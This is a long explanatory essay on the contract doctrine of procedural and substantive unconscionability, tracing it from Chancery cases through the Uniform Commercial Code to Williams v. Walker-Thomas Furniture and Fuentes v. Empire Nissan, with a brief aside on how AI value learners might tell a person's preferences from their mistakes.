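# Procedural and substantive unconscionability as a test for bargains that betray a person's real interests

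## What the doctrine says and why it has two parts

Unconscionability is a doctrine of contract law that allows a court to refuse to enforce a contract, or to strike out or soften one of its clauses, because the bargain was grossly unfair when the parties made it. It is an exception to the strong general rule that adults are bound by what they sign, whether or not they read it, and that judges do not ask whether the deal was a good one. The older defenses, such as fraud, duress and illegality, are fairly narrow. Unconscionability covers bargains that fall outside them but still seem too unfair to enforce. Most American courts consider both how the contract was made and what it provides. Lawyers call a defect in the bargaining *procedural* unconscionability and gross one-sidedness in the terms *substantive* unconscionability. Courts in England, Canada and Australia apply related doctrines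 that descend from the same English cases.

### From Chancery to the Uniform Commercial Code

Those cases come from the Court of Chancery, which for centuries was separate from the common-law courts and granted relief on grounds of conscience, under the body of law known as equity. Many concerned "expectant heirs", young men who had no ready money and borrowed against their expected inheritance on terrible terms. Saunders writes in *Corrupt Bargains and Unconscionable Practices*, a study of the seventeenth-century cases, that modern courts and scholars have traced the doctrine to these suits. Chancery would usually set the bargain aside once the heir repaid what he had actually received.

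The best-known case of this kind, Earl of Chesterfield v. Janssen, came before Lord Chancellor Hardwicke around 1750. According to an account reprinted by Chest of Books in *Of A Charge For Compensation For Risk Incurred Part 3*, a man of thirty named Spencer borrowed £5,000 and promised to pay £10,000 if he outlived his grandmother, the Duchess of Marlborough, who was about eighty. If she outlived him, the lender would lose his money. Spencer outlived her by two years, and his executors then asked the court to release his estate from the debt. The judges held that the loan was not usury, because the lender had run a real risk. They would have set it aside as unconscionable, but Spencer had made it binding by confirming the debt with a new bond after the duchess died, when he was no longer waiting for his inheritance.

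Hardwicke's opinion is also the source of a formula that lawyers still repeat. He reasoned that a judge may presume fraud from a bargain which "no man in his senses and not under delusion would make" and which "no honest and fair man would accept" (quoted in Spanogle, 1969, *Analyzing Unconscionability Problems*). The judge uses the terms to infer the state of mind of the person who agreed to them. Hardwicke distinguished this kind of fraud from two others, which Putney's *Classification Of Fraud* lists as fraud by actual imposition and fraud that a judge presumes from the circumstances and condition of the parties. The distinction between the terms of a bargain and the way it was made is therefore much older than the names "substantive" and "procedural" unconscionability.

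For a long time the doctrine mainly limited remedies. A chancellor who found a sale of land unconscionable would refuse to order the parties to complete it, leaving the disappointed side to sue for damages at common law. According to *A Consent Theory of Unconscionability* (DiMatteo and Rich, 2006), the Uniform Commercial Code turned this into a rule about whether the contract binds at all. The Code is a model statute on commercial dealings that American states began to adopt in the 1950s. Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting, put the rule in section 2-302. By 1969, forty-seven states had enacted the section, by Spanogle's count; California and North Carolina had adopted the Code without it. The article containing the section governs only sales of goods, but courts have since applied the doctrine to loans, leases, employment contracts and much else.

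The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-302* has the standard wording. If a judge, not a jury, finds a contract or clause unconscionable, the judge may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce the rest without the clause, or limit how the clause applies to avoid an unconscionable result. Both sides must first have a chance to present evidence on the term's commercial setting, purpose and effect, because a clause that looks outrageous to an outsider may make sense in a particular trade. The section doesn't define "unconscionable". On Spanogle's reading, Llewellyn intended this, because lawyers who knew exactly what was allowed would draft their forms to the limit.

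A judge must also assess unfairness as of the day of contracting. The law professor Arthur Leff, in *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967), found that the drafters added this limit only in 1955, to stop courts from applying hindsight, even though a New York law-reform commission had asked them to cover hardship that arose later. The limit makes sense because most important clauses in a sales contract decide who will bear a loss if something goes wrong, so they will look harsh to whoever bears it. A buyer who gives up the warranty on a machine for a lower price has not made a bad choice merely because the machine later breaks.

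The rule is hard to apply, as Campbell Soup v. Wentz (1948) shows. A farmer named Wentz had agreed to sell his carrots to Campbell at a fixed price, but by delivery time the market price had tripled, and he broke the contract. The court refused Campbell's request to order delivery because the company's printed form was too one-sided. For instance, if Campbell rejected the carrots, Wentz could not sell them elsewhere without its consent. Yet Campbell had never invoked that clause against him. As Leff pointed out, the term that hurt Wentz was the price, which was presumably negotiable and fair when the parties set it. The court judged the terms without hindsight, but it gave relief to a farmer whose only problem was that the market price had risen.

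The drafters attached an official comment to the section, which the D.C. Council prints with the District of Columbia's code. Its test is whether the clauses are so one-sided as to be unconscionable in the circumstances of the time, which is circular. Its statement of purpose has had far more influence. The aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to disturb an "allocation of risks because of superior bargaining power". Unequal power alone will therefore not undo a hard bargain between a rich company and a poor customer.

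Courts have built the procedural half of the doctrine on surprise and oppression. Surprise means terms that are hidden, illegible or hard to understand. Oppression means pressure, or the absence of any real chance to negotiate or refuse. Leff complained that "oppression" was almost perfectly ambiguous, since it could describe either what one party did to the other during the bargaining or how burdensome the finished contract was. If it did refer to the bargaining, he thought, it had to mean something between duress, which was already a defense, and superior bargaining power, which the drafters had said they would leave alone, and that left very little room. Spanogle found room there by distinguishing the stronger party's power from its conduct. A court can object to that party's refusal to discuss any term, where the refusal brings in harsh terms, without objecting to its power.

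Oppression usually arises in a contract of adhesion, a standard form that the stronger party drafts and offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Not every printed form is a contract of adhesion. Two businesses that exchange order forms could negotiate the small print, though they usually choose not to. In a contract of adhesion, the drafter has something like a monopolist's power, at least for that transaction, because there is no other seller, every seller uses the same form, or the customer knows of nowhere else to go. Such contracts are still ordinarily binding. Leff gave the example of the telephone company, whose customers cannot escape its charges merely by showing that they had no chance to negotiate.

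### Leff's two names and the drafters' confusion

Leff coined the labels "procedural" and "substantive" after noticing that the ordinary contract defenses fall into two groups. Fraud and duress concern what happened between the parties while they were making the contract, as when someone signs at gunpoint. Illegality concerns the contents of the contract, however freely the parties agreed to them. If the law forbade people to own horses, for example, a contract to sell one would fail. Nobody could tell from section 2-302 whether unconscionability was a weaker version of fraud and duress or of illegality.

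If the doctrine concerns process, the judge is asking whether this person really chose these terms, and a careful choice should settle the matter. But a careful choice is irrelevant if the doctrine concerns substance, because the judge is then deciding what nobody may agree to. Leff argued that the drafters never properly faced this difference, citing the series of drafts, which moved from one position to the other and then to neither.

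The first version, from 1941, focused heavily on process. If both parties had turned their attention to a term and the result reflected "a considered bargain on that particular point", the term stood, however harsh it was. A party who argued over every clause and lost every time would still be bound by the contract. Where a block of printed clauses departed from the ordinary rules in an unbalanced way, the party relying on a clause had to prove that the other knew what was in it and intended it to apply. But Leff found a case that this draft did not clearly resolve, in which the weaker party read, understood and disliked a clause but was in no position to get it changed. That party knew what the clause said and assented to it, but most people would not call this bargaining.

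The drafting committee withdrew that version as too unpredictable to administer. Its 1943 replacement was much narrower. An ordinary buyer could attack printed clauses only if the contract as a whole was unconscionable and he had not read them; a merchant who signed after a reasonable time to read could not. In 1944 the drafters removed the reference to reading, and by 1948 they had extended the section to contracts of all kinds and to single clauses. Their 1949 comment reversed the 1941 position, saying that a court could strike a clause even if the complaining party had agreed to it deliberately and with full knowledge. A year later the drafters deleted this radical but clear statement and replaced it with language about preventing unfair surprises. In 1952 they added "oppression" without explaining it.

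Leff concluded that the Code's drafters "fudged". They had found it very difficult to describe the kind of bargaining that ought to protect a contract, and banning some terms however freely chosen would have lost the Code political support. Bernard Broeker, a member of the committees that worked on the sales article, protested in 1951 that he saw no reason why he should not be "allowed to make an unconscionable contract". His objection is serious if the doctrine is about substance alone, because then it overrides people who knew what they were doing.

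Another problem with the 1941 draft was that it treated gross imbalance both as a vice in itself and as evidence that no real agreement had taken place, on the reasoning that nobody silently consents to such lopsided clauses. Llewellyn told the American Law Institute in 1944 that a person who signs the other side's form expects the smaller slice of the cake and will put up with a division of 60 to 40 or even 75 to 25, but has not tacitly agreed to 99 to 1. Later cases inherited this confusion, with courts objecting to the lopsided division and also treating it as proof that the choice was defective.

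### How courts combine the two parts

Replying to Leff two years later, Spanogle argued that the doctrine normally requires both kinds of abuse. He said Leff had shown the weakness of each taken alone but had not asked what a court should do when it finds both. Spanogle's example was a fine-print clause that lets a lender repossess goods after the borrower defaults. The borrower may well not have noticed the clause, but any borrower should expect it, and its content is unobjectionable. Spanogle's argument seems right as an account of what judges do. But as he admitted, it does not answer Leff's other complaint, that neither the section nor its comment gives much help in deciding how harsh is too harsh.

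DiMatteo and Rich list three ways courts have combined the two parts. Some courts require a threshold amount of both. Others require both on a sliding scale, so that a worse process makes up for less extreme terms and vice versa. California's courts use this version, as in Fuentes v. Empire Nissan (2026). Still others will act on strong evidence of either part alone. Most courts have looked for both, following the formula of Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965), which combines an absence of meaningful choice with terms that unreasonably favor the other side.

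The differences are easier to see in symbols. Let *p* stand for how defective the process was and *s* for how one-sided the terms are, both starting from zero. No court can measure either one, and Leff warned that the language of weighing can suggest false precision, but the logical form is clear enough.

| Rule | The court may intervene when |
|---|---|
| Both required | *p* and *s* each reach a fixed minimum |
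| Sliding scale | *p* and *s* are both above zero, and *s* reaches a minimum that falls as *p* rises |
| Either one enough | *p* reaches a high minimum, or *s* does |

A car-rental form might have a clause in pale grey type on the back that charges $60 for a cleaning worth $20. The surprise is serious, but the overcharge is fairly modest. A court that requires a fixed amount of both procedural and substantive unconscionability will probably enforce the clause, whereas a court using a sliding scale may strike it down because the process was so bad. In a second case, the clerk slowly reads aloud a clause that makes the renter liable for the full value of the car if there is a single scratch. The customer is experienced, has five other rental firms across the road, understands the clause and signs. The terms are dreadful, but the process is close to faultless. If it is entirely faultless, the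 clause survives even on the sliding scale, which still requires some procedural defect. Only a court that accepts substantive unconscionability alone can strike it down, and that court has returned to the approach in the drafters' comment of 1949, deciding what people may not agree to.

Requiring both parts is therefore more than a precaution. Evidence of a bad process gives the court a reason to doubt that the signature reflects what the signer wanted, and evidence of bad terms gives it a reason to think the doubt matters. The drawback is that a court applying this rule must uphold an appalling bargain if the signer understood what they were agreeing to, and must also uphold a decent one that someone signed without reading.

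### Three ways for a bargaining process to fail

The word "procedural" is still too broad, because it covers failures that have different causes and need different remedies. Spanogle combined several of them when he observed that the typical consumer has not read the form, and could neither understand nor change it if he had. Two later writers did much to separate them. Alan Schwartz, in *A Reexamination of Nonsubstantive Unconscionability* (1977), examined individually the grounds that courts tended to lump together, such as a buyer's poverty, ignorance and weak bargaining position. Melvin Eisenberg, in *The Bargain Principle and Its Limits* (1982), proposed more specific tests for particular kinds of bad bargain, including those made in distress, those too complex for the person making them, and those that follow unfair persuasion. Drawing on both, we can distinguish misunderstanding, faulty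 reasoning and lack of options.

Misunderstanding means not knowing the terms. A traveler at an airport car rental counter initials a box on a screen, believing that it confirms the mileage, but she has bought insurance. She may have excellent judgment and plenty of other firms to choose from, but she did not know what she was agreeing to. Lawyers call this defect surprise, and clear disclosure would normally cure it.

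Someone can also understand the terms and weigh them badly. A man signs a one-year gym contract, knowing that he cannot cancel, because he is sure he will go four times a week, although he was equally sure last year and went only nine times in total. Larger print would not have helped him, because he already understood the terms. Eisenberg's concept of transactional incapacity describes a defect of this kind, in which a person of ordinary intelligence who can run his own life may still lack the aptitude or experience to judge a particular complicated deal. The official comment does not obviously cover faulty reasoning, since the gym concealed nothing and pressured no one. Faulty reasoning is also the most dangerous of these defects for a court to recognize, because a judge can describe almost any choice he or she dislikes as a failure to weigh things properly.

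A lack of options is a different problem. A woman locked out of her house on a freezing night reaches the only locksmith who answers the telephone, and he wants four times the usual price. She understands the price, reasons correctly that paying it is better than freezing, and agrees. Her choice is sound, and the problem, if there is one, is the set of options she had. This is the core of what lawyers call oppression. Schwartz's objection is strongest here. Striking down a term because the buyer was poor or had nowhere better to go does not give her a better option, and if sellers respond by withdrawing the offer, she loses the best one she had. Eisenberg's strongest example supports intervention. A driver lies injured in the desert, and a passing geologist will take him to town only in exchange for most of his wealth. Eisenberg would have a court reduce the promise to a fair payment for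 the rescue, and it is hard to believe that this would prevent many rescues. Whether a court helps or harms people with few options seems to depend on whether the other side would still have dealt with them on fairer terms, which is a question of fact that cannot be answered by calling the bargain oppressive.

All three people left the same evidence, a recorded agreement to pay. This is a problem for a value learner, an AI system that infers what a person wants, or what is in the person's interests, from behavior and other evidence. If it treats every agreement as a preference, it will conclude that the traveler wanted insurance and that the man wanted a gym contract he would hardly use. If it treats every agreement that turns out badly, or that an observer finds distasteful, as a mistake, it will overrule people who knowingly chose something unusual. Neither approach works for the locksmith's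 customer, who preferred paying to freezing but showed no liking for the price. More data of the same sort will not help, because there is a formal proof that behavior alone does not distinguish preferences from errors. The system also needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a mistake. Unconscionability cases are a possible source of one, because in each of them a judge had to decide whether to hold someone to a signature, and usually had to give reasons.

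## Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965), where process and terms were both in doubt

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on credit from Walker-Thomas Furniture Company, a store in Washington, D.C. When she fell behind on her payments, the company sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957, including goods she thought she had paid for. Her appeal produced the most famous American opinion on unconscionability. She had grounds to object to both the process and the terms, since she had probably never read the clause that put all her furniture at risk, and the clause itself looked harsh. Because both faults were present, it is hard to tell which one persuaded the judges, or whether either shows that she made a mistake.

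### Fourteen contracts and a stereo

Williams signed fourteen contracts on the same printed form, which described her as renting the goods. As Judge J. Skelly Wright explained in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965), the company kept title to each item until her monthly payments added up to its stated value, and could repossess the item if she missed an installment. The contracts were in substance sales on credit, with the goods as collateral.

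Her purchases started small. *Some Economic Insights into Application of Payments Doctrine* (Bowers, 2014) reprints the list of goods from the court order that allowed the company to seize them. The list, which probably follows the order in which she bought the goods, starts with a wallet, two pairs of draperies, an apron set and a potholder set. Later entries include beds, sheets, a typewriter and toy guns with holsters, and the last two are a washing machine and a stereo.

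She bought the stereo on April 17, 1962, for $514.95. She still owed $164 on earlier purchases, so her debt rose to $678. She was raising seven children on a government relief payment of $218 a month. The company's staff knew her income, because the back of the stereo contract listed the amount and the name of her social worker. The company's lawyers later claimed that she had testified to having some other income. According to Bowers, the company's agents visited customers' homes on the day the relief checks arrived, cashed them on the spot, kept the monthly installment and handed over the rest.

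Williams defaulted soon after buying the stereo. Wright put her total purchases by then at $1,800 and her payments at $1,400, while Bowers, drawing on earlier research into the case, gives about $1,500 and $1,056. By either account, she had paid at least 70 percent of the total.

Accounts also differ on what the company recovered. Farr (2023), in *The Other Walker-Thomas*, a draft study of how law schools teach the case, writes that a US marshal seized everything Williams had bought. Bowers, citing the company's brief, writes that the company recovered only a chest, a folding bed, the washing machine and the stereo, because the rest was no longer there. Bowers is probably right, because the brief was written closer to the events and is more specific, although the company's lawyers had a reason to make the seizure look small.

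The appeals court heard a second case alongside Williams's. William and Ruth Thorne had bought goods worth $1,855 over four years and paid $1,422 before they defaulted, according to *Thorne v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 1964). Their last purchase was a sofa, three tables and two lamps. They had been customers of the store for more than twenty years.

### How the clause spread each payment

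The dispute concerned one long sentence in the form. Under it, a customer who already owed the company money would pay a single combined installment, and all her payments would be "credited pro rata on all outstanding leases, bills and accounts". Pro rata means in proportion to the balance on each item, so if an item accounts for a fifth of what she owes, a fifth of every payment goes towards it.

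Suppose a customer still owes $40 on a bed when she buys a stereo for $160, and she pays $20 a month towards both. The bed accounts for a fifth of her $200 debt, so $4 of the first payment goes to the bed and $16 to the stereo. That leaves balances of $36 and $144, so the bed is still a fifth of the debt and the next payment is divided the same way. After five months she has paid $100, more than twice what she originally owed on the bed, and she still owes $20 on it. She owns neither item until the tenth payment, which clears both balances. If her payments went to the oldest debt first, she would own the bed after two months.

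| Rule | Owed after five payments | Goods the company can take | Owed after eight payments | Goods the company can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | Bed $20, stereo $80 | Both | Bed $8, stereo $32 | Both |
| Oldest first | Bed $0, stereo $100 | Stereo | Bed $0, stereo $40 | Stereo |
| Newest first | Bed $40, stereo $60 | Both | Bed $40, stereo $0 | Bed |

The same result holds for any balances and payments. Let *b* be the balance on one item and *B* the total debt. A payment of *p* reduces the item's balance to *b*(1 − *p*/*B*) and the total to *B*(1 − *p*/*B*). The item's share of the debt stays the same, so *b* cannot reach zero before *B* does. A new purchase raises *B* but not *b*, so the old item gets a smaller share of each later payment. As long as Williams bought something new before clearing the whole account, the company could keep a claim on her first draperies indefinitely.

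The clause did not change how much she owed. In the example, the customer owes $100 after five payments under all three rules. The rules differ only in which goods the company can take if she stops paying, so a customer who always paid could go years without seeing any effect from the clause.

### Wright's two parts and his argument about consent

The District's local appeals court had reluctantly ruled for the company in 1964. Its judges condemned the company for selling a $514 stereo to a woman in Williams's position and said they could have helped her under a statute like Maryland's law on installment sales. Because the District had no such law, they held her to the contract and asked Congress to consider passing one.

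Wright, writing for two of the three judges on the federal appeals court, held that the local judges already had the power to help Williams. Congress enacted section 2-302 for the District only after she signed her contracts, so it did not govern them, but Wright treated it as persuasive authority for developing the common law in the same direction. Bowers reports that her legal-aid lawyers relied at first on public policy and on the claim that nobody can consent to terms she does not understand. The appeals court then appointed an outside lawyer to brief unconscionability, and Wright followed that brief closely.

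On the first part of his formula, the "absence of meaningful choice", Wright told judges to look at all the circumstances. A gross inequality of bargaining power can remove a meaningful choice. Judges should also consider how the contract was made, including whether each party, given his or her education, had a reasonable opportunity to understand it, or whether the seller hid the important terms in fine print and played them down. On the second part, whether the terms unreasonably favor the other side, he adopted the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin's test of whether the terms are so extreme as to appear unconscionable by the morals and business practices of the time and place. That is nearly as circular as the official comment on section 2-302. It does let judges use other sellers' practices as evidence, but this could work against a customer like Williams. If every store that sold to poor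 families used the same clause, business practice would count in the clause's favor.

Wright said that someone who signs a contract without knowing its terms ordinarily takes the risk that they are one-sided. But if a person with little bargaining power signs a commercially unreasonable contract, knowing little or nothing of its terms, it is "hardly likely that his consent" extended to all of them. In that case, Wright said, a judge should ask whether the terms are too unfair to enforce.

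Wright was making a claim about what probably went on in the signer's mind, and some of the facts he relied on support it better than others. Ignorance of a term is good evidence that the signer did not really agree to it, but weak bargaining power is not, since the locksmith's customer had none and knew exactly what she was accepting. An unreasonable term is some evidence, assuming that few people would knowingly accept it. In a footnote, Wright also treated harsh terms as evidence that the parties had unequal power, and quoted Lord Hardwicke's line about the bargain no man in his senses would make. A judge who follows the opinion closely can therefore use the same harsh clause three times, as evidence of unequal power, as evidence that the customer did not consent, and as the reason for refusing to enforce the contract. The two parts of the test are supposed to check each other, and they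 cannot do that if one supplies most of the evidence for the other.

Under Wright's opinion, a lack of real consent only removes the usual rule against questioning a contract's terms. A judge can then examine the terms, and a fair one survives even if it was in the fine print. Holding every unread term void would have undone most consumer contracts.

### Danaher's dissent and what Williams knew

Judge Danaher dissented from Wright's opinion and would have upheld the decision for the company. He noted that the local court had made no finding of sharp practice, and he thought Williams "seems to have known precisely where she stood". He wrote that what is a luxury to one person may be a necessity to another, and that a washing machine might even earn its owner an income. He asked whether the public should now oversee how people spend their relief money. Many people on relief need credit, he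 added, and the businesses willing to take a long chance on them expect their prices to cover the risk. He supposed that people in the District signed thousands of installment contracts every year, and said nobody could know how the decision would affect those contracts.

This is a persuasive defense of the stereo purchase. Williams knew what a stereo was, what it cost and what her income was, and she may have wanted music in the house a great deal. The local judges had been indignant that the company sold an expensive stereo to a mother on relief, but a judge's belief that she should have spent the money on something else does not show an error in her reasoning.

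Danaher cited no evidence, however, that Williams understood the clause. She testified that she thought each item became hers once she had paid enough to cover it. She apparently understood her position on the stereo, but not that the store could still take back the beds.

Historical research has made Williams's account more believable. According to Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's 2018 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the legal historian Anne Fleming found that the company's salesmen folded the form so that only the signature line showed, and told Williams to "just sign". The form began with an instruction, in capital letters, to read it before signing, but the fold hid it. When pressed in court about the pro rata term, Williams finally answered, "You are asking me about reading things that I never had to read."

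The local court had applied the ordinary rule that a signature binds whether or not the signer read the contract. That rule is a defensible way to decide who should bear the loss, because otherwise anyone could escape a contract by not reading it. But it doesn't establish what Williams knew, since a person can be entirely to blame for not reading a clause and still not know what it says.

### What the court left undecided

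Wright did not decide whether the clause was unconscionable. The trial judge had made no findings on the point, so the appeals court sent both cases back for further proceedings. According to Bowers, the parties then settled, and no court ever ruled on whether the clause was too unfair to enforce. *Unconscionability in Consumer Sales Contracts*, a 1966 case note, correctly reported the outcome as an order to take more evidence. Later writers have often made the decision sound more final. For instance, Russell (2019) writes in *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death* that the court "invalidated" the clause.

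The record was thin partly because of the strategy Williams's lawyers chose. One of them later explained that they wanted a precedent on a question of law rather than isolated findings of fact, and had not asked for a jury. The strategy helped establish the doctrine, but it left later readers with few details about how Williams came to sign.

Legislators dealt with the clause more directly. Fleming found that the litigation brought together reformers who pressed Congress for new rules on installment sales, and the District eventually banned the clause. The Uniform Consumer Credit Code, a model statute from 1968, requires sellers who consolidate debts in this way to apply payments to the oldest purchase first. Bowers lists eleven states that adopted some version of that rule. Their legislatures did not have to decide what Williams had understood, because the rule protects customers whether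 or not they read the form.

Arthur Leff, one of the opinion's first critics, ended *Unconscionability and the Code* with the early cases under section 2-302, in which he saw a tendency he called dangerous, though understandable. He complained that the court in Williams did not say which defect mattered. The complaint is fair, because the possible defects lead to quite different results for the next customer. If the problem was that the clause was hidden from Williams, the salesman need only show it to the next customer and explain it. If it was her weak bargaining power, almost any credit contract that a poor person signs is open to attack. If the clause was intolerable in itself, a rich customer should escape it too. And if the company was wrong to sell a stereo to a woman on relief, it should have refused her business even on a form with no pro rata clause.

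### Whether an informed buyer would have refused

Not knowing about a clause is harmless if the person would have accepted it anyway. The traveler who buys car insurance by accident has not lost much if she would have bought it on purpose. So it matters whether the pro rata clause was a bad deal for a customer in Williams's position, and writers on law and economics have debated this for decades.

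Richard Epstein, a law professor known for defending freedom of contract, made the best-known case for the clause in 1975. Household goods often lose value faster than the buyer pays for them. A $515 stereo might fetch only $250 a few months later, when the buyer still owes $450 on it. A seller with no other security would lose $200 if she stopped paying then. If the seller also has a claim on the goods she bought earlier, it can recover more, and she has a stronger reason to keep paying. The seller can then charge less, or give credit to people it would otherwise turn away. On this view, Williams accepted the clause in return for credit, and she might well have thought the trade worthwhile.

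The argument makes sense for a bed or a washing machine but is harder to apply to potholders. Bowers, who also defends the clause, explains that buyers cannot tell what condition repossessed household goods are in and suspect that something is wrong with them, so the goods sell for very little. Repossession therefore takes a working bed from the family and brings the company only a few dollars. For the oldest items on the list, repossession and resale may have cost more than the goods would bring, so the company's claim on them was useful mainly as a threat.

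The threat can still do some good, because customers who fear losing their furniture are less likely to default, which should make credit cheaper for everyone. Most customers then gain a little, but the few who default lose a lot. Bowers notes that the cases do not address whether a clause that is harsh on one customer can be justified by its benefit to the others. If the question is what Williams herself would have chosen, that benefit seems to count only if some of it reached her as a lower price, or as credit she could not otherwise have had.

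Epstein's defense also assumes that the market passes such savings on and weeds out clauses that cost buyers more than they save. Russell Korobkin, a law professor who applied behavioral economics to the case in 2004, questioned this. Shoppers can keep only a few features in mind, such as price, monthly payment and appearance, and sellers have to compete on those. Hardly anyone compares repossession clauses. A store that offered a gentler one would bear the cost and win no extra customers, so every store may end up with a harsh clause even if buyers would gladly have paid a little more for a better one. If so, customers' continued signing is poor evidence that the clause was worth it to them.

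Korobkin's argument does not prove that the clause was bad, because a term that nobody reads may still happen to suit the people who sign it. The question would be settled by comparing the losses the clause caused with how much it reduced the price of credit or increased its supply, but the judges had no evidence for that comparison.

Bowers goes further in defending the clause, claiming that the alternative would have left Williams worse off. As he sees it, stores first sell a poor customer cheap things because they do not yet know whether she will pay. By paying reliably for five years, Williams earned the chance to buy a washing machine and a stereo on credit. The clause also let her combine her purchases into a single modest installment instead of taking on a second one. If the law required the store to apply her payments to the oldest goods first, she would own worn curtains while the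 company could still take the washing machine. He argues that a sensible buyer would rather have her payments go to the newest and most valuable things.

Bowers is right that such a buyer might prefer a newest-first rule, but the company was not offering one. Its clause should be compared with the oldest-first rule that Williams thought she had. In the example of the bed and the stereo, if the customer defaults after five payments, the company can take the stereo under either rule, but the pro rata clause lets it take the bed as well. So the clause does nothing to protect the washing machine that Bowers is worried about. He also finds it mysterious that the company did not insist on oldest-first, which he thinks would have suited it better. This seems less mysterious given that its own clause gave it a claim on both the newest goods and the old ones.

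Bowers's remaining argument is that stores would lend less if they lost their claim on the older goods. That may be true, particularly if people kept paying because they feared losing their children's beds. But he argues from economic theory and doesn't compare prices or default rates at stores with and without the clause, so it is difficult to know how large the effect would be.

He also makes a stronger point, that a judge who merely strikes out the clause may not change anything. Under the general law, a customer who owes several debts can say which one a payment is for, and if she says nothing, the creditor can choose. Williams does not seem to have given any instructions, and the company's receipts apparently showed that it was applying her payments pro rata, so she could have lost the same furniture without the clause. To give her the contract she thought she had signed, a judge would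 have had to replace the clause with a rule that payments go to the oldest debt first, as the legislatures later did.

### Which defect the record supports

There is little evidence that Williams reasoned badly. She had kept up her payments for nearly five years, which suggests that she was fairly good at judging what she could afford. The stereo roughly quadrupled her debt, and she defaulted soon afterwards, but Wright's opinion gives no reason for the default. Calling the purchase reckless because she later defaulted would rely on hindsight, which judges are supposed to avoid under section 2-302.

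Farr's draft gives another reason to be careful here. Williams was Black. None of the opinions mentions this, and the law professor Blake Morant confirmed it only in the 1990s, through an attorney who had worked with her legal-aid office. Farr argues that the facts the judges did mention, above all her poverty, her relief payments and the seven children she was raising alone, fit two old stereotypes of Black women, the "welfare queen" and the bad mother. A reader influenced by those stereotypes will easily see buying the stereo as irresponsible. But a view about what a woman like her ought to want is not evidence that she failed to get what she did want.

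A lack of options is more plausible, but nobody proved it. Wright referred to "little bargaining power, and hence little real choice" without saying which other stores would have sold to Williams, or on what terms. The Federal Trade Commission did not publish its study of the District's retail credit market until 1968, three years after the decision. It is reasonable to suspect that few stores would have sold to her, and Bowers's own account supports this suspicion. The reputation for reliability that Williams had built up was probably worth much less at a store that did not know her, so each payment tied her a little more closely to Walker-Thomas. If she had nowhere else to go, that would explain why she accepted the company's terms, but it would not show that she was wrong to accept them.

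The evidence for misunderstanding is much better. The clause was in what the local court called "extremely fine print", and even Wright found it obscure. She testified that the salesmen hid the text and told her to sign. That testimony was in her own interest, but it fits with everything else that is known about how the company sold its goods. She may well have realized, as Bowers objects, that each new purchase gave her longer to pay off the old ones, but that is quite different from knowing that the company could take the first bed if she missed a payment on the stereo.

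Her repeated signatures are weak evidence against this. If someone buys the same brand of coffee fourteen times, we can be fairly sure she likes it, because she has tasted it. Williams signed the clause fourteen times without feeling its effect, since it did nothing until she defaulted. A value learner that treated each contract as fresh evidence of approval would grow more confident that she approved of a clause she had never had the chance to judge. The misunderstanding does not depend on her being poor or badly educated. Wilkinson-Ryan points out that anyone who has clicked "I agree" without opening the terms has done much the same thing.

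All this supports the conclusion that Williams did not knowingly choose the pro rata clause, but it does not show what she would have done if the salesman had unfolded the form and explained it. She might have asked for different terms or decided not to buy the stereo. She might also have signed anyway, since the clause would cost her nothing as long as she kept paying, and she had been doing that for almost five years.

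## Fuentes v. Empire Nissan (2026), where the process was bad and the terms might be fair

In Williams's case, the clause was both hidden and harsh. Evangelina Yanez Fuentes's dispute with a California car dealership comes closer to separating these two faults. The dealership handled the signing of her arbitration agreement badly, and even the judges who ruled in its favor called the hard-to-read print a problem. But most of the agreement bound both sides equally. California's courts had to decide whether a signature obtained this way can hold a person to terms that may be fair.

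### Five minutes and a blurred paragraph

According to the California Supreme Court's February 2, 2026 decision in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.*, the dealership gave Fuentes a packet of job-application papers and five minutes to complete it. She spent most of that time filling in the application form. She was told that the papers concerned her application, her references and a drug test, and that she had to complete them to work there. She was also told to hurry because the drug-testing facility was about to close. Nobody mentioned arbitration or invited questions, and she did not receive a copy.

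On one page of the packet, the company had squeezed a paragraph of about 900 words into 35 lines, about three inches tall. The type was tiny and blurred, one sentence ran to 214 words, and the paragraph named six statutes. The trial judge could barely find the arbitration provision even though he knew what he was looking for. Like the Walker-Thomas form, the page carried an instruction in capital letters not to sign before reading it.

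Fuentes worked at the dealership for about two and a half years and then took medical leave for cancer treatment. A year later she asked for a brief extension, and the company fired her. When she sued for wrongful discharge, the company asked the court to send the case to arbitration, a private hearing in which someone other than a judge or jury decides the dispute.

An appendix to the California Court of Appeal's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.* (2023) reprints the whole page in ordinary type. In its long paragraph, Fuentes and the company both gave up the right to go to court over almost any employment dispute. The arbitrator had to be a retired California judge, follow the law and the usual rules of evidence, and give written reasons. Fuentes could still file a charge with a government agency, but she could not join other employees in a group claim. These terms are not obviously terrible.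 Someone with a modest claim might prefer a private hearing if it was quicker and cheaper, but someone who had lost her job during cancer treatment might well prefer a jury.

The best evidence of one-sidedness came from two nearly identical confidentiality agreements that the company had Fuentes sign after the arbitration agreement. They barred her from disclosing trade secrets or taking the dealership's business opportunities for herself. Only the company would ever sue under them. They allowed it to seek injunctions and entitled the winner of any "legal action" to attorney's fees, but did not mention arbitration. If they let the company go to court while Fuentes had to arbitrate, the bargain as a whole favored the company.

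### Why illegible print counts only once

The trial judge found "a very high degree of procedural unconscionability" and a low to moderate degree of substantive unconscionability, and refused to order arbitration. He based the substantive finding on the company's apparent freedom to sue in court under the confidentiality agreements and on the fine print, which he had already used to show that the process was bad. He relied on Davis v. TWC Dealer Group (2019), in which a different panel of the Court of Appeal had struck down a very similar form at a Toyota dealership and treated its illegible type as a defect of substance as well as process.

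The Court of Appeal reversed him in 2023 by two votes to one. Justice Wiley, for the majority, asked readers to imagine shrinking the type of a fair contract until nobody could read it without a strong magnifying glass. The signer would not know what it said, but its division of rights and duties would be just as fair. He therefore grouped tiny type with confusing legal language and time pressure, which stop people from understanding a deal. He also rejected the Davis panel's other objections to the form, including the employer's failure to sign it. A missing signature "cannot make a fair deal unfair", he wrote, and the company's consent was not in doubt because it had written the agreement and was trying to enforce it.

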